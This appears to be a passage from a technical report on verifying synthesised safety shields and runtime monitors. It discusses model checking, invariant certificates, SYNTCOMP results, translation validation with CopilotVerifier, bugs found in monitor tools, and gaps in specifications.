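| Separate checker, shared parser | The parsed specification and model | Errors in solving the game, building the circuit or optimising it | Parsing errors, wrong rules, a wrong model |
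| Separate tool chain | The specification and model files | The same errors, plus parsing errors | Wrong rules, a wrong model |
| Separately written specification and model | The original requirements | The same errors, plus mistakes in formalising the requirements | Wrong requirements, assumptions that both teams made |
| Trials of the real system | The judgement of what counts as safe | Faults anywhere, including sensors and wiring | Faults that the trials do not trigger |

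The check must also examine the artifact that could contain the error. Even a completely separate tool chain cannot find a compiler bug by reading only the source code.

A separate tool chain is the degree of independence most relevant to the dispute over correct-by-construction shields, because it can catch the bugs that the theorem doesn't rule out. Checking the rules themselves requires a separately written specification, preferably one that describes safety in a different way. For the crossing, a second team could model how long vehicles take to clear the junction and check whether two can collide. This could reveal that rule 3 lacks a minimum duration.

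An incident in 2005 shows how a shared mistake in the requirements can defeat a separate monitor. An Airbus A340 lost power in two engines over Europe although its other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two fuel computers and used the one that appeared healthier, but that computer could not send commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored that device's alarms unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to the same flawed idea of how to judge a fuel computer's health. They suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks, a property that would come from the safety case instead of the software requirements.

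Trials can expose faults that every formal check assumes are absent, but they cover only some situations. Before the Qantas accident, peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations had all missed the flaw in how the computers handled false readings. The accident is the only known time that flaw caused a pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours.

Shields can also share faults with the controller. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends separating protective components from a robot's planner because the planner and its learned model of the world may share an error. A shield built from the same model would contain the same error. Littlewood and Rushby account for shared mechanisms by adding a term m to their bound, which becomes m + f × p. Suppose a sensor shared by the controller and the shield causes one undetected violation per 100,000 hours. With the earlier figures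 for f and p, the bound rises from one to eleven violations per million hours, and proving the shield correct would remove only one of the eleven.

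## Whether synthesis tools deliver what their theorems promise

An engineer can re-check a generated shield without knowing anything about the controller it will guard. Engineers usually connect the shield to a stand-in that may output any value at any step, then use a model checker to search every state the combination can reach. If none of those states breaks the specification, the shield enforces it for every possible controller. Bloem and colleagues' first shield tool could pass its finished circuits to the model checker VIS.

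### Searching every reachable state

For the crossing, the model checker takes the optimised shield, which has five latches, and the specification as a diagram with three safe states and an error state. The emergency signal p and the requested lights h and f may take any values. The diagram changes state according to the lights that the shield shows, h' and f'. From the initial state, the checker tries all eight combinations of p, h and f and records which new states they lead to. It then does the same from each new state until it finds no more.

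With 32 possible latch patterns and 3 safe diagram states, there are at most 32 × 3 = 96 combinations of shield state and safe diagram state, and at most 96 × 8 = 768 steps to try. A computer can try them all in a fraction of a second. But each extra latch can double the number of states, so fifty latches can hold more than a quadrillion patterns. Model checkers can still check many large circuits by representing whole sets of states as formulas.

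Because the search covers the optimised circuit, it can expose a bug in any program that helped produce that circuit. For example, the checker would find the misplaced inverter that turns the farm road green when an emergency vehicle approaches. It would detect the fault at the first step, by trying p = 1 with two reds requested, and print those inputs so the engineers could reproduce it.

If a shield relies on an environment model, the combination must include that model too. Otherwise, the checker would report violations that the model rules out, such as the water tank overflowing after a sudden jump in level.

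The engineers must also specify every property they want checked. A shield that always shows two reds would pass because it obeys all three rules. To catch it, they need a separate property that limits interference, for example that the shield changes a legal request only during the k steps after an illegal one.

### Testing a proposed invariant

A full search is often unnecessary if the synthesis tool also outputs an *invariant*, a set W of states that the system is supposed never to leave. A logic solver then looks for counterexamples to three conditions:

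1. All initial states are in W.
2. Every step from a state in W ends in W, whatever the controller and the environment do.
3. W contains no unsafe state.

Each condition concerns a single state or a single step, so the solver does not have to check long executions. If it proves that no counterexample exists, the system stays safe forever, by the same induction as for the winning region.

W is a *certificate*, evidence that others can check without trusting its source. A bug in the synthesis tool can produce a wrong W, which would normally make the check fail. It cannot make a faulty shield pass, because any set that meets all three conditions proves safety, even if it is only part of the winning region.

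A failed check is harder to interpret. Suppose a shield for the crossing stores the lights it last showed, and the tool proposes a W that contains every combination of lights and memory in which the lights are safe. One of these combinations has the farm road green while the memory records two reds. If the controller then requests green for the highway, the shield treats the request as legal and passes it on, so green switches directly from one road to the other. The solver reports this as a step that leaves W. In a real run, the memory always matches the lights, so this combination never occurs. Once the tool restricts W to combinations in which the memory matches the lights, the check succeeds. After a failed check, engineers therefore need either a better W or a full search before they can conclude that the shield is faulty.

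An optimiser can cause the same difficulty by re-encoding the shield's memory after the tool has computed W. The safety track of the Reactive Synthesis Competition avoids this by requiring each submitted circuit to compute its commands from the current inputs and the specification's own state variables (Jacobs, Basset and colleagues, 2017, *The 4th Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2017)*). The submitted file must also include the specification, and the organisers check that it follows the format, because an altered copy of the specification could otherwise let a faulty circuit pass.

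### Unconfirmed circuits in the competition

The competition has applied such checks to many tools, and its reports separate wrong circuits from circuits that nobody managed to check. *The Second Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2015)* (Jacobs, Könighofer and colleagues, 2016) describes the 2015 rules. Tools had an hour to solve each safety game, and a circuit counted as a solution only if a model checker confirmed it within another hour. Tools earned one point for a correct answer and lost four for a wrong one. The organisers never had to apply the penalty. They attributed this to most of the problems being public beforehand and to entrants being allowed to resubmit a tool if testing exposed bugs.

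The best single-core configuration, a version of a tool called AbsSynthe, solved 161 of the 239 problems in the synthesis track. In many of the remaining cases, the tools found no answer in time. But this configuration also produced 16 circuits that the model checker could not confirm. Jacobs and colleagues tried two other leading model checkers on some of these circuits, but they could not confirm them either.

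Such a timeout leaves open whether the circuit is correct, but it still affected the ranking. Among the configurations that could use several cores, Demiurge won with 180 confirmed circuits and correct reports that no solution exists, against 167 for AbsSynthe. Checks timed out on another 20 circuits from AbsSynthe and one from Demiurge, so AbsSynthe would have won if the organisers had accepted circuits without checking them. The organisers suspect that Demiurge's circuits were easier to check partly because they were usually smaller.

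In 2016 the organisers began to let tools submit a winning region with each circuit as a *witness*, their word for a certificate. A program tried the invariant check first, and a full model checker took over if that failed or timed out. Jacobs and Bloem (2016), in *The Reactive Synthesis Competition*, report that 3 of the almost 1,000 circuits submitted with a winning region remained unconfirmed, compared with 14 of about 400 submitted without one.

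Those two groups of circuits came from different tools, so the witnesses may not explain the whole difference. AbsSynthe offers a better comparison because it adopted witnesses between the 2015 and 2016 contests. Its five configurations left 87 circuits unconfirmed in 2015. In 2016, its six configurations left 3, according to the results in *The 3rd Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2016)* (2016). The tool and the set of problems also changed, but hardly enough to explain such a large drop.

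Since 2024, the hardware model checking competition has required any model checker that declares a circuit safe to supply a certificate, which is evidence that a separate program can test. If shields were verified the same way, users would need to trust the certificate checker, a much simpler program, instead of the model checker.

Certificates are harder to produce for rules that require something to happen eventually. Jacobs and Bloem explain that these certificates also need a ranking function, roughly a measure of progress towards the required event. In their preliminary experiments with one popular class of such specifications, checking a circuit often took much longer than generating it. Shields largely avoid this problem because they enforce rules about what must never happen.

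### Wrong circuits

The reports on the contests from 2015 to 2018 record four wrong circuits, all from Acacia4Aiger in 2016. That year the competition added a track for rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which can also require that something eventually happens. Acacia4Aiger was one of three entrants in that track. The model checker confirmed 133 of its circuits and rejected four, so about 3% of those that received a verdict were wrong. The penalty for wrong circuits lowered its score from 133 to 117, just below a tool that had solved 119 problems.

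The developers fixed the bug after the contest, and the corrected version solved all four problems. The bug could have been in the translator for the input format or in the step that turned strategies into circuits, both of which they had added for the new track.

| Contest | Track | Wrong circuits | Most unconfirmed circuits from one competing configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Safety | 0 | 20 |
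| 2016 | Safety | 0 | 11 |
| 2016 | LTL | 4 | 20 |
| 2017 | Safety | 0 | 2 |
| 2017 | LTL | 0 | 20 |
| 2018 | Safety | None reported | 1 |
| 2018 | LTL | 0 | 23 |

After the 2016 contest, Jacobs and Bloem argued that no tool with wrong results should be able to win, and announced that future contests would disqualify such tools. The 2017 rules still listed the four-point penalty, but the rules for 2018 to 2021 allowed no erroneous results.

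The contests also exposed faults outside the competing tools. In 2017, tests before the contest revealed problems in programs that the synthesis tools called as subroutines, and the developers of those programs fixed them. The competition software also reported that one of AbsSynthe's circuits had failed its check, but Jacobs and colleagues found that the model checker had crashed, so they counted the circuit as neither right nor wrong. If a checker wrongly approved a circuit, there would be no crash to reveal the mistake.

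A synthesis tool can have a bug even when a contest finds no wrong circuits, as the 2018 results for ltlsynt illustrate. One of its configurations used a new, incremental method of determinisation. It solved 214 problems, and the model checker found no wrong circuits, according to Jacobs, Bloem and colleagues (2019) in *The 5th Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2018)*. Jacobs and colleagues later described the method as "bugged" in their report on the contests of 2018 to 2021, and the developers had removed it by the 2019 contest. The bug evidently made none of the confirmed circuits wrong, but another 19 circuits from the same configuration never received a verdict.

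How a tool encodes its circuits can determine whether they can be checked. Strix, which won the LTL track in 2018, entered three configurations that differed only in the step from strategy to circuit. The most direct encoding left 17 circuits unconfirmed. An encoding that gave each component of the specification its own latches left only 6 and also solved the most problems. An engineer who plans to verify a shield can therefore choose an encoding that makes verification easier, even if another would give a smaller circuit.

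It is less clear how the organisers treated unconfirmed circuits in the later contests. In their report on 2018 to 2021, they call verification unnecessary for synthesised systems, although they model checked every strategy. If a circuit was too large to check, they assumed it was correct, and they say this happened only a handful of times. That does not fit the 2018 LTL results, which list 140 timeouts across all configurations, though many were probably on the same problems. At the time, Jacobs and colleagues did not count those circuits as solved. If the organisers did accept unchecked circuits in later years, they relied on the construction alone for the largest circuits, which are also the hardest for people to review.

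The later report gives no count of wrong circuits for 2019 to 2021. The most recent figures are from Egolf and colleagues, who checked circuits produced by ltlsynt, the winner in 2025. They confirmed 354 circuits and found none wrong, but the checks timed out on another 42.

The safety track is the most relevant to shields, and the reports mention no wrong circuits there. This is good evidence that mature programs for solving safety games rarely produce faulty circuits. It is weaker evidence about a tool that has not yet been tested outside its development team, because entrants could fix bugs found in tests before each contest, and Jacobs and Bloem note that some did so every year up to 2016. Shield tools also perform steps that the contest does not test, such as building the automaton that detects the controller's violations. Checking the finished shield covers those steps too.

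### When a tool reports that no shield exists

A synthesis tool can also be wrong when it reports that nothing can enforce the specification. In 2016 the competition required no evidence for this answer. The organisers checked it against what they already knew about the problem or, if they knew nothing, against the answer most tools gave. If several tools shared a faulty library, they could all give the same wrong answer.

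This kind of error produces no faulty shield, but it can still make a system less safe, because engineers who believe the report may relax a rule that a shield could have enforced. Jacobs and Bloem suggest having tools produce a *counter-strategy*, a way for the environment to force a violation whatever the shield does. A model checker can test a counter-strategy much as it tests a shield, but with the roles reversed. It lets the shield's commands take any value and checks that a violation always follows.

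At the crossing, for example, someone might add a rule that the highway must always be green. The counter-strategy is to set p = 1, which forces the shield to break either the new rule or the rule about emergency vehicles. This confirms the tool's answer and shows the engineers which rules conflict.

### Checks in current shield tools

Tempest, the synthesis tool behind Pranger and Könighofer's library, is built on a probabilistic model checker called Storm. A shield produced this way still needs an independent check, because the model checker does the synthesis, and a bug in it could put a wrong number in the table of risks that the shield uses to make decisions. Pranger and Könighofer describe one phase that computes this table and another that applies it while the agent runs, but they describe no independent check between the two.

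Programs that compute such probabilities usually improve an estimate step by step. A simple program may stop when the estimate has almost stopped changing, even though it is still far from the true value. A *sound* method guarantees a limit on the remaining error. Pranger and Könighofer added sound methods for models in which other agents may act as opponents, and their library now uses them by default. This removes one way for a correctly written program to give a wrong answer, but it doesn't protect against ordinary programming errors.

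An invariant check has a close equivalent for risks. Suppose the table puts the risk in some state at no more than 3%. If the agent brakes there, it has a 2% chance of an immediate accident and otherwise reaches a state whose listed risk is 1%. The risk of braking is then

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0298

so braking justifies the 3% entry. If the entry were 2%, the checker would have to find a better action or reject the table. When every entry passes this one-step test and every unsafe state has a risk of 100%, none of the entries is too low. Some may be too high, in which case the shield blocks more than it needs to. For a rule about the next 15 steps, the table needs a separate entry for each number of steps remaining.

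A separate model checker could also recompute the risks. PRISM, another probabilistic model checker, can read Tempest's models because they are written in its language. Using Storm would add little, because Tempest already depends on it. Comparing two independent shield generators would be harder, since Pranger and Könighofer know of no other tool that synthesises shields for probabilistic environments.

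Any such check has to allow for the library's fallback rules. In some states, every action may exceed the 5% risk threshold. A shield that acts before the agent chooses then permits the least risky actions, so a checker that looked for permitted actions above the threshold would report a fault in a shield that was working as designed. The engineers would still want a list of those states, because the threshold does not protect the agent there.

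A shield that acts after the agent chooses an action has a different weak point, the user-supplied function it calls to replace a blocked action. Pranger and Könighofer mention a fixed action such as braking as a simple option, but braking could be too risky in some states, such as when another vehicle is close behind. A short program can find these cases by running the function for every blocked action and looking up the risk of the replacement.

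## Whether the running code matches the synthesised design

A model checker can confirm that a shield's design obeys its rules, but many shields run as software, so a person or program must turn the design into code. The water tank shield shows what can go wrong in this step. Its design is a table of permitted valve settings for each water level and stage of the valve rule, and it should stop the inlet valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres.

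| Fault | What might happen at the water tank |
|---|---|
| Error in the code generator | The code tests for a level above 95 litres instead of 93 |
| Number overflow | The code stores tenths of a litre in one byte, which holds at most 255, so 93.5 litres becomes 16.7 |
| Floating-point rounding | A level of 93.000001 litres rounds to exactly 93, and the shield lets the valve open |
| Memory fault | The code reads past the end of the table and treats whatever it finds there as a permitted setting |
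| Compiler optimisation | The compiler assumes that a sum never overflows and deletes the line meant to catch an overflow |
| Wrong wiring | The sensor measures the empty space above the water instead of the depth |

The rounding error in this example is harmless, but such errors can add up over repeated calculations.

The best evidence about these faults comes from generated runtime monitors, and much of it also applies to shields. Both components read inputs at every step, update a small memory and compute an output, so a method that finds a bad memory access in one can find it in the other. Timing and crashes matter more for a shield. A slightly late alarm may still be useful, but a shield must output its command within the step. The controller keeps running as before if a monitor crashes, whereas a shield crash either blocks all commands or lets them all through unchecked.

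### Three remedies

*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways to verify generated code. The most thorough is to prove the generator correct once, for every program it will ever produce. Vélus, a compiler for the reactive programming language Lustre, is an example. Its developers used the proof assistant Coq to prove that each stage of translation, down to machine-level code, preserves the program's behaviour. They built Vélus on CompCert, a verified compiler for C. Such projects have tended to take several people several years.

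Another remedy is for the generator to attach a checkable proof, or the material for one, to each program. *Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications* (Finkbeiner, Oswald and colleagues, 2020) describes a compiler that does this for monitors written in the specification language Lola. The compiler produces a Rust program with annotations stating what must be true at each function and loop. A separate toolkit, Viper, then tries to prove the annotations automatically.

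Lola's definition refers to the whole history of the inputs, but the program keeps only the last few values. The compiler therefore adds a *ghost memory*, a complete record that exists only for the proof. Viper proves that the working memory always matches the latest part of this record. Engineers can then delete the ghost memory without changing what the monitor does.

Compilation took less than ten milliseconds, but the proofs took far longer and varied from run to run. For a drone altitude monitor, the median over 20 runs was 225 seconds. For a network traffic monitor, it was about 15 minutes, although one run took nearly 90 minutes.

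A third monitor, which tracked the phases of a drone's flight, failed verification because its specification could divide by zero. Even a correct compiler would have carried that fault into the code. Finkbeiner and colleagues rewrote the specification without division and ran the proof repeatedly. Four runs succeeded, two had not finished after three hours, and four crashed or reported that some annotations might not hold. An engineer who ran the proof only once could easily have concluded that the monitor was faulty.

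The remaining remedy, *translation validation*, proves that each generated program behaves as its source design does, so the generator needs neither changes nor a correctness proof. Scott and colleagues chose this approach for CopilotVerifier, which checks the C code that Copilot generates. They had a working compiler to verify and a limited budget, and they finished in just under a year. The verifier has 1,854 lines of code, plus 871 lines added to an existing library. Translation validation and the checking of attached proofs must be repeated for every new monitor, whereas the Vélus proof covers all programs.

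### How CopilotVerifier matches streams to memory

Scott and colleagues explain their method with a thermostat. A probe delivers the temperature as a number from 0 to 255, which represents −50 °C to 100 °C. The Copilot specification describes *streams*, which are endless sequences of values. One stream contains the temperatures in degrees, preceded by five starting values of 19.5. Another contains the average of the latest five values. If the average falls below 18, the monitor calls the function heaton, and if it rises above 21, the monitor calls heatoff. These functions are *triggers* in Copilot's terminology, and the engineers who install the monitor have to write them.

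A C program cannot store an endless stream, so the generated code keeps five temperatures in a *ring buffer*, an array in which each new value overwrites the oldest. An index marks the oldest value. Once per tick, a function named `step` computes the average, calls a trigger if necessary, stores the new temperature and advances the index by one.

Suppose the first two readings are 150 and 95, which represent about 38.2 °C and 5.9 °C.

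| Steps taken | Latest five values of the stream | Buffer in C memory | Index | Average | Trigger in the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5 | 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5 | 0 | 19.5 | none |
| 1 | 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 38.2 | 38.2, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5 | 1 | 23.2 | heatoff |
| 2 | 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 38.2, 5.9 | 38.2, 5.9, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5 | 2 | 20.5 | none |

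The stream and the buffer contain the same values in a different order. CopilotVerifier treats the two states as matching after n steps if, for every i from 0 to k − 1,

stream value at position n + i = buffer[(index + i) mod k]

Here k is the buffer's length, 5, and "mod k" wraps the index back to the start of the array after it passes the end. In the second row of the table, for instance, i = 4 gives position (1 + 4) mod 5 = 0, where the program has stored the newest value, 38.2.

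The verifier then uses a logic solver to prove three conditions:

1. The stream and the buffer match at the start.
2. If they match before a step, they also match after it.
3. In every step, the specification and the C program call the same triggers with the same arguments.

For the second condition, the verifier fills the buffer with symbols that stand for any values, rather than with particular temperatures. It assumes that the stream holds the same values and runs both sides for one step. The solver then searches for values that would break the match. Once the conditions are proved, the same kind of induction as for the winning region shows that the two sides agree forever. Such a relation between the states of two systems is called a *bisimulation*. The solver proves only the separate conditions, and the argument that they together establish a bisimulation is ordinary mathematics done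 outside the solver.

The thermostat requires five proofs about the starting values and 44 about the step. Of those 44, ten compare values, thirty show that the program stays within the bounds of its array, and four concern the triggers.

"Equal outputs on equal inputs" therefore means that for every possible sequence of readings, and at every step, the C program calls the triggers that the specification requires. By default, the verifier also rejects any program that could perform an operation with an undefined result in C, such as adding 1 to the largest number a variable can hold. Another setting accepts a program that fails only on inputs for which the specification is undefined too. That setting would be a poor choice for a shield, because a shield gives no protection while it is down, even if its design has the same flaw.

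The guarantee does not cover mistakes in the specification or how long a step takes. To use the method for a shield, engineers would compare the commands the shield issues instead of the triggers.

### Eight issues in Copilot

Scott and colleagues ran the verifier on examples from Copilot's test suite and found bugs in Copilot. They cite eight issues, all of which the developers have since fixed.

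| Kind | Issue |
|---|---|
| Memory safety | The generated code accessed a buffer outside its bounds |
| Memory safety | Streams of arrays led to code with undefined behaviour |
| Wrong C code | A basic example with structs, which group several values together, produced invalid code |
| Wrong C code | The compiler Clang rejected the code for delayed streams of arrays or structs |
| Wrong C code | Appending values to a stream of arrays produced incorrect code |
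| Wrong C code | Declaring a stream with an array of structs caused a compiler error |
| Mismatched meaning | The generator did not choose operations correctly for the types of the values |
| Mismatched meaning | The function signum gave different results in Copilot and in C |

The signum function should return −1 for negative numbers, 0 for zero and 1 for positive numbers, but the generated C code returned 1 for zero. If a car's shield used this function to decide whether the gap to the car ahead was shrinking, the faulty code would treat a constant gap as a shrinking one, and the shield might brake for no reason.

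At least two of the eight issues stopped the code from compiling, so an engineer would have noticed them long before a flight. The signum bug is more worrying because the program compiles, runs and gives the right answer for every number except zero and the special value "not a number". Scott and colleagues think the Copilot group's tests with random specifications could have caught some of these bugs but would probably have missed some of the memory faults.

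### What the proof takes on trust

CopilotVerifier analyses LLVM bitcode, a lower-level form that Clang produces from the C code. A library called Crucible expresses the bitcode's behaviour as formulas for the solver, and another library, CopilotTheorem, does the same for the specification. A bug in Clang, either library or the solver could let a faulty monitor pass. Scott and colleagues acknowledge that they have no robust way to test whether CopilotTheorem represents the Copilot language correctly, beyond careful engineering and comparing it by hand with Copilot's interpreter.

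The verifier always runs Clang at its lowest optimisation setting, because at higher settings Clang replaces an array of length one with a plain variable and the verifier can no longer match the stream to its buffer. Engineers may still use a higher setting when they compile the monitor for the vehicle, but then they also have to trust Clang's optimiser. CompCert could close this gap, and it now supports more types of processor than when the Copilot group first tried it. Another option is a second round of translation validation, from C to machine code, which the developers of the seL4 operating system kernel have used.

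Floating-point arithmetic is another weak point. Solvers have limited support for it, so by default the verifier treats each operation as *uninterpreted*. It checks that the C program applies the same operations to the same values in the same order, without working out the results. Scott and colleagues used this approach on a monitor that uses square roots and division to warn when a drone gets too close to another aircraft. The solver proved the main condition in less than a second. The proof shows that the C program carries out the specified calculation, but not that the calculation is accurate or that it never divides by zero.

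The approach can also reject correct programs. If the thermostat specification leaves the division of 150 by 255 until the monitor runs, Clang instead does it at compile time and puts 0.5882353 into the program. The solver then has to compare a division with a number, and cannot prove that they are equal. An optional setting models the standard rules of floating-point arithmetic, but it fails on functions such as sine.

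A shield can have a rounding problem even when its code matches its design. The proof about its winning region may assume exact numbers, while both the design and the code round them. The designers then need to add a safety margin or include the rounding in the environment model.

Like an invariant check, the verifier can also fail on a correct program because it includes states that never occur. In an example from Scott and colleagues, a stream that alternates between 1 and 0 selects an entry from a two-element array, but the solver checks the case where the buffer contains 7. The engineer can supply the missing fact, but the verifier assumes it without proof, so a mistaken assumption could let a faulty monitor pass.

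The verifier also assumes that the trigger functions do not overwrite the monitor's memory or perform undefined operations. In a shield, the code that sends the command to the valve or the brakes would need to be checked for the same faults.

The proof doesn't cover the wiring to the sensors. Suppose an engineer connects the thermostat to a probe that already reports degrees Celsius. In a room at 25 °C, the monitor receives 25, interprets it as about −35 °C and calls for heat. Goodloe, Scott and Perez, in *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification*, warn that errors in connecting a monitor can make a whole mission fail. Their group at NASA, which has flown verified monitors on drones, built a tool called Ogma that generates the connecting code. Engineers then have less code to write by hand, but they still have to give Ogma the right information about the sensors.

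### Testing other monitors against a proved one

Schneider and colleagues proved the monitor VeriMon correct in the proof assistant Isabelle, with one proof covering the large class of formulas it accepts. The definitions and proofs take up about 3,000 lines. Isabelle generates the program in OCaml, and about 130 lines of unverified code connect it to MonPoly's parsers. On a test formula, VeriMon handled roughly 4,000 events per second, compared with 23,000 for MonPoly.

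Even a slow monitor can serve as a reference for *differential testing*, in which testers run two programs on the same inputs and investigate every difference. Schneider and colleagues generated 1,000 random formulas for each combination of formula size and number of variables, and ran each formula on four random event logs. Besides the error in MonPoly's optimised code, they found that MonPoly could report a violation at a position beyond the end of the log. They also found three kinds of discrepancy in DejaVu, which were less severe and all involved formulas with equalities. DejaVu's developers had already documented the cause of at least one.

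Basin, Dardinier and colleagues (2020), in *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic*, repeated the exercise with a faster and more expressive version. They compared it with MonPoly and two other monitors, Aerial and Hydra. The tests revealed five further classes of problem in MonPoly:

- It reported some results one time point late.
- It withheld some results until a sufficiently large gap in time occurred.
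- It handled default values wrongly when adding up whole numbers. While investigating this, the researchers also found that it crashed when asked for the median of an even number of text strings.
- It computed some minimum and maximum values incorrectly as old data dropped out of the time window.
- It accepted formulas with empty time intervals and gave wrong answers for them.

They describe one problem in Hydra, which did not report some results as early as it could at the end of a log. They also proposed fixes, and MonPoly's development version now includes the MonPoly fixes.

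These counts mix faults of different kinds. The first two problems in MonPoly and the one in Hydra only delayed correct answers. Such a delay hardly matters in a monitor that analyses old logs, but in a shield it could let a dangerous command through. The problem with minimum and maximum values produced wrong answers and came from a specialised algorithm for formulas that use them. Together with the 2019 error, this suggests that optimised code is a good place to look for bugs.

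The newer VeriMon outperformed MonPoly on formulas that combine many kinds of event, so a verified monitor need not be slow. However, its proof is about five times as long as the original, and it still relies on 170 lines of unverified connecting code.

Monitors can also justify each verdict separately. *A Verified Proof Checker for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Herasimau, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2024) presents a verified program that checks the proofs a monitor produces with each verdict. A shield could justify each command in the same way, but the check would have to finish before the command was due, and the shield would need a safe response if the check failed.

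### Rewriting R2U2 in Rust

R2U2 is a monitor for small embedded computers, and engineers have used it on a sounding rocket and in the knee joint of the robot Robonaut 2. Its one fixed program reads each specification as a table of instructions, so engineers do not have to generate and verify a new program for each one. In *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems*, Aurandt, Jones and Rozier point out that verifying each new monitor can take a lot of work, as it did for Lola. They also object that proof assistants usually generate code in languages such as OCaml, which engineers rarely deploy on real systems. However, Finkbeiner and colleagues think that programs able to interpret any specification are especially hard to verify, because they are more complicated than code compiled for a single one.

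Aurandt and colleagues translated R2U2 by hand from C into safe embedded Rust, which runs without an operating system and prevents memory faults such as writing past the end of an array. Rust prevents such a write by stopping the program, so a shield written in Rust would still need a proof that this never happens.

They also wrote mathematical proofs for R2U2's operators, and this exposed errors that had survived several releases. R2U2 evaluates a formula piece by piece and passes results between the pieces through queues. In one version, the program reported a queue as empty whenever its read and write positions coincided, so a queue with a single slot never delivered anything. Later releases fixed some of these errors, but version 3.0 still needed two extra slots in every queue to hide the rest. The corrected version doesn't need the extra slots.

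Verus, a verification tool for Rust, then found several places where whole-number arithmetic could overflow. By default, when a number grows too large in a Rust program compiled for release, it wraps around to a negative one, so a monitor that checks whether a value is above a limit could miss the violation. Aurandt and colleagues switched to *saturating* arithmetic, which stops at the largest or smallest possible number, and added a flag that signals to the rest of the system when this happens.

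The researchers used Verus to check the code of 25 operators against 487 lines of formal conditions. Verus could not verify floating-point numbers, some uses of references, or the modulo operation, which the queues need to wrap around. The verification also did not cover C2PO, the compiler that prepares specifications for R2U2. A bug in C2PO could make a correct program monitor the wrong rule. To cover some of these gaps, the researchers exhaustively tested the operators that look ahead in time.

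The new version was also 1.5 to 10.5 times faster than the C version, depending on the benchmark, mostly because it needs fewer instructions for each formula. On a 48 MHz microcontroller, it averaged between 2.5 and 8 milliseconds per step. These figures are measurements rather than proven limits, so a shield with a strict deadline would need further evidence of its worst-case running time.

### Verified code for components that enforce

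There is much less published evidence about verified code for components that change or block what a system does. The closest example to a shield is VeriPhy, a tool chain for producing verified controller programs that Bohrer and colleagues presented in 2018. Schneider and colleagues describe it as an extension of ModelPlex, which synthesises correct-by-construction monitors for physical systems. VeriPhy adds a verified path from those monitors to executable code, ending in a verified compiler. Schneider and colleagues note that the logic behind both tools cannot easily express rules with time limits.

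*Authorisation engines*, which decide whether to allow or refuse requests to a computer service, also enforce rules. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes how Amazon replaced one written in Java. Its engineers found it more effective to write a new engine in Dafny, a language designed for verification, than to prove the old one correct. They then translated the new engine into readable Java. Even with a proof, they compared its behaviour with the existing system's on 10¹⁵ samples from real use, to check that the specification matched what the existing system did. An authorisation engine has an easier task than a shield because it can refuse a request, whereas a shield may have to find a safe command for a moving vehicle.

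A small shield can also be tested on every possible input, which would be impractical for most monitors. The water tank has 600 ordinary states and the controller can request two valve settings, so there are 1,200 cases. If the shield's output depends only on the state and the request, a test program can run the compiled shield on its target processor for every case and compare each output with the table. This would expose errors from both the code generator and the compiler, without relying on a model of C. A shield that reads two 32-bit numbers has more than 10¹⁹ possible inputs, so its engineers would need a proof or a careful selection of tests.

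## Whether the specification and the environment model are right

A test of all 1,200 cases could show that the water tank's shield runs exactly as designed, but a wider inlet pipe could still make the tank overflow, because the theorem behind a shield is only an implication:

if every step of the real system agrees with the environment model, then no state ever breaks the specification

Könighofer (2026), in the lecture *Safe Autonomous Agents via Shielding*, describes an accurate world model as the central assumption of shielding. The theorem's conclusion is also limited to the rules that somebody wrote down. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a shield can keep a car out of every state marked "collision" but cannot make the car's vision system recognise an object.

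### A correct shield with a missing rule

Suppose the engineers at the crossing forget rule 3, which requires both lights to be red for a step before green passes to the other road. The tool then produces the three-gate shield for rules 1 and 2. Suppose also that the controller switches green directly from the farm road to the highway when no emergency vehicle is near.

| Step | Controller requests | Two-rule shield shows | Three-rule shield shows |
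|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Farm road green | Farm road green | Farm road green |
| 2 | Highway green | Highway green | Both red |
| 3 | Highway green | Highway green | Highway green |

The two-rule shield passes the switch unchanged, and a lorry from the farm road may still be in the crossing when the highway traffic starts. Yet the shield is provably correct. It has no memory, so a model checker needs to try only the eight combinations of p, h and f, and none of them produces two greens or any green while p = 1. A second synthesis tool or a machine-checked proof would give the same result, since each would define safety by the same two rules.

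Testing might not expose the gap either, because this direct switch appears only if the last car leaves the farm road at a rare moment. It is one of the two bugs that Bloem and colleagues planted in their controller.

Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, explain why synthesis tools catch only some specification errors. A tool reports when the rules demand so much that no design can satisfy them, but if they demand too little, it returns one of many possible designs without indicating which of its features the rules required. In their example, an arbiter that shares a resource between two processes must never grant access to both at once and must eventually grant every request. A tool may return an arbiter that responds to requests, or one that alternates between the processes even when neither has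 requested access. They conclude that nobody can define a complete specification formally, because completeness depends on what the user intended.

Arbitrary choices of this kind affect shields less, because a shield changes the controller's output only when that output breaks a rule. But where a rule is missing, the system relies entirely on a controller that the engineers didn't trust enough to run without a shield.

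### Conditions hidden in the construction

Some conditions come from the synthesis method. Engineers can let Bloem and colleagues' tool assume that the controller already obeys some of the rules. The tool then adds a bit to the game's state that is permanently set once the controller breaks one of those rules. The algorithm counts every later state as a win for the shield, so it can pick whatever outputs make the circuit smaller.

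Suppose the engineers assume that the controller obeys rule 2. The other bug that Bloem and colleagues planted leaves the farm road green when an emergency vehicle approaches. One such mistake would set the bit, after which the shield could show two greens at any time. A model checker that made the same assumption would still pass the shield. Engineers can avoid this by assuming nothing about the controller. Bloem and colleagues note that this simplifies the construction, though it gives the tool less freedom in designing the circuit.

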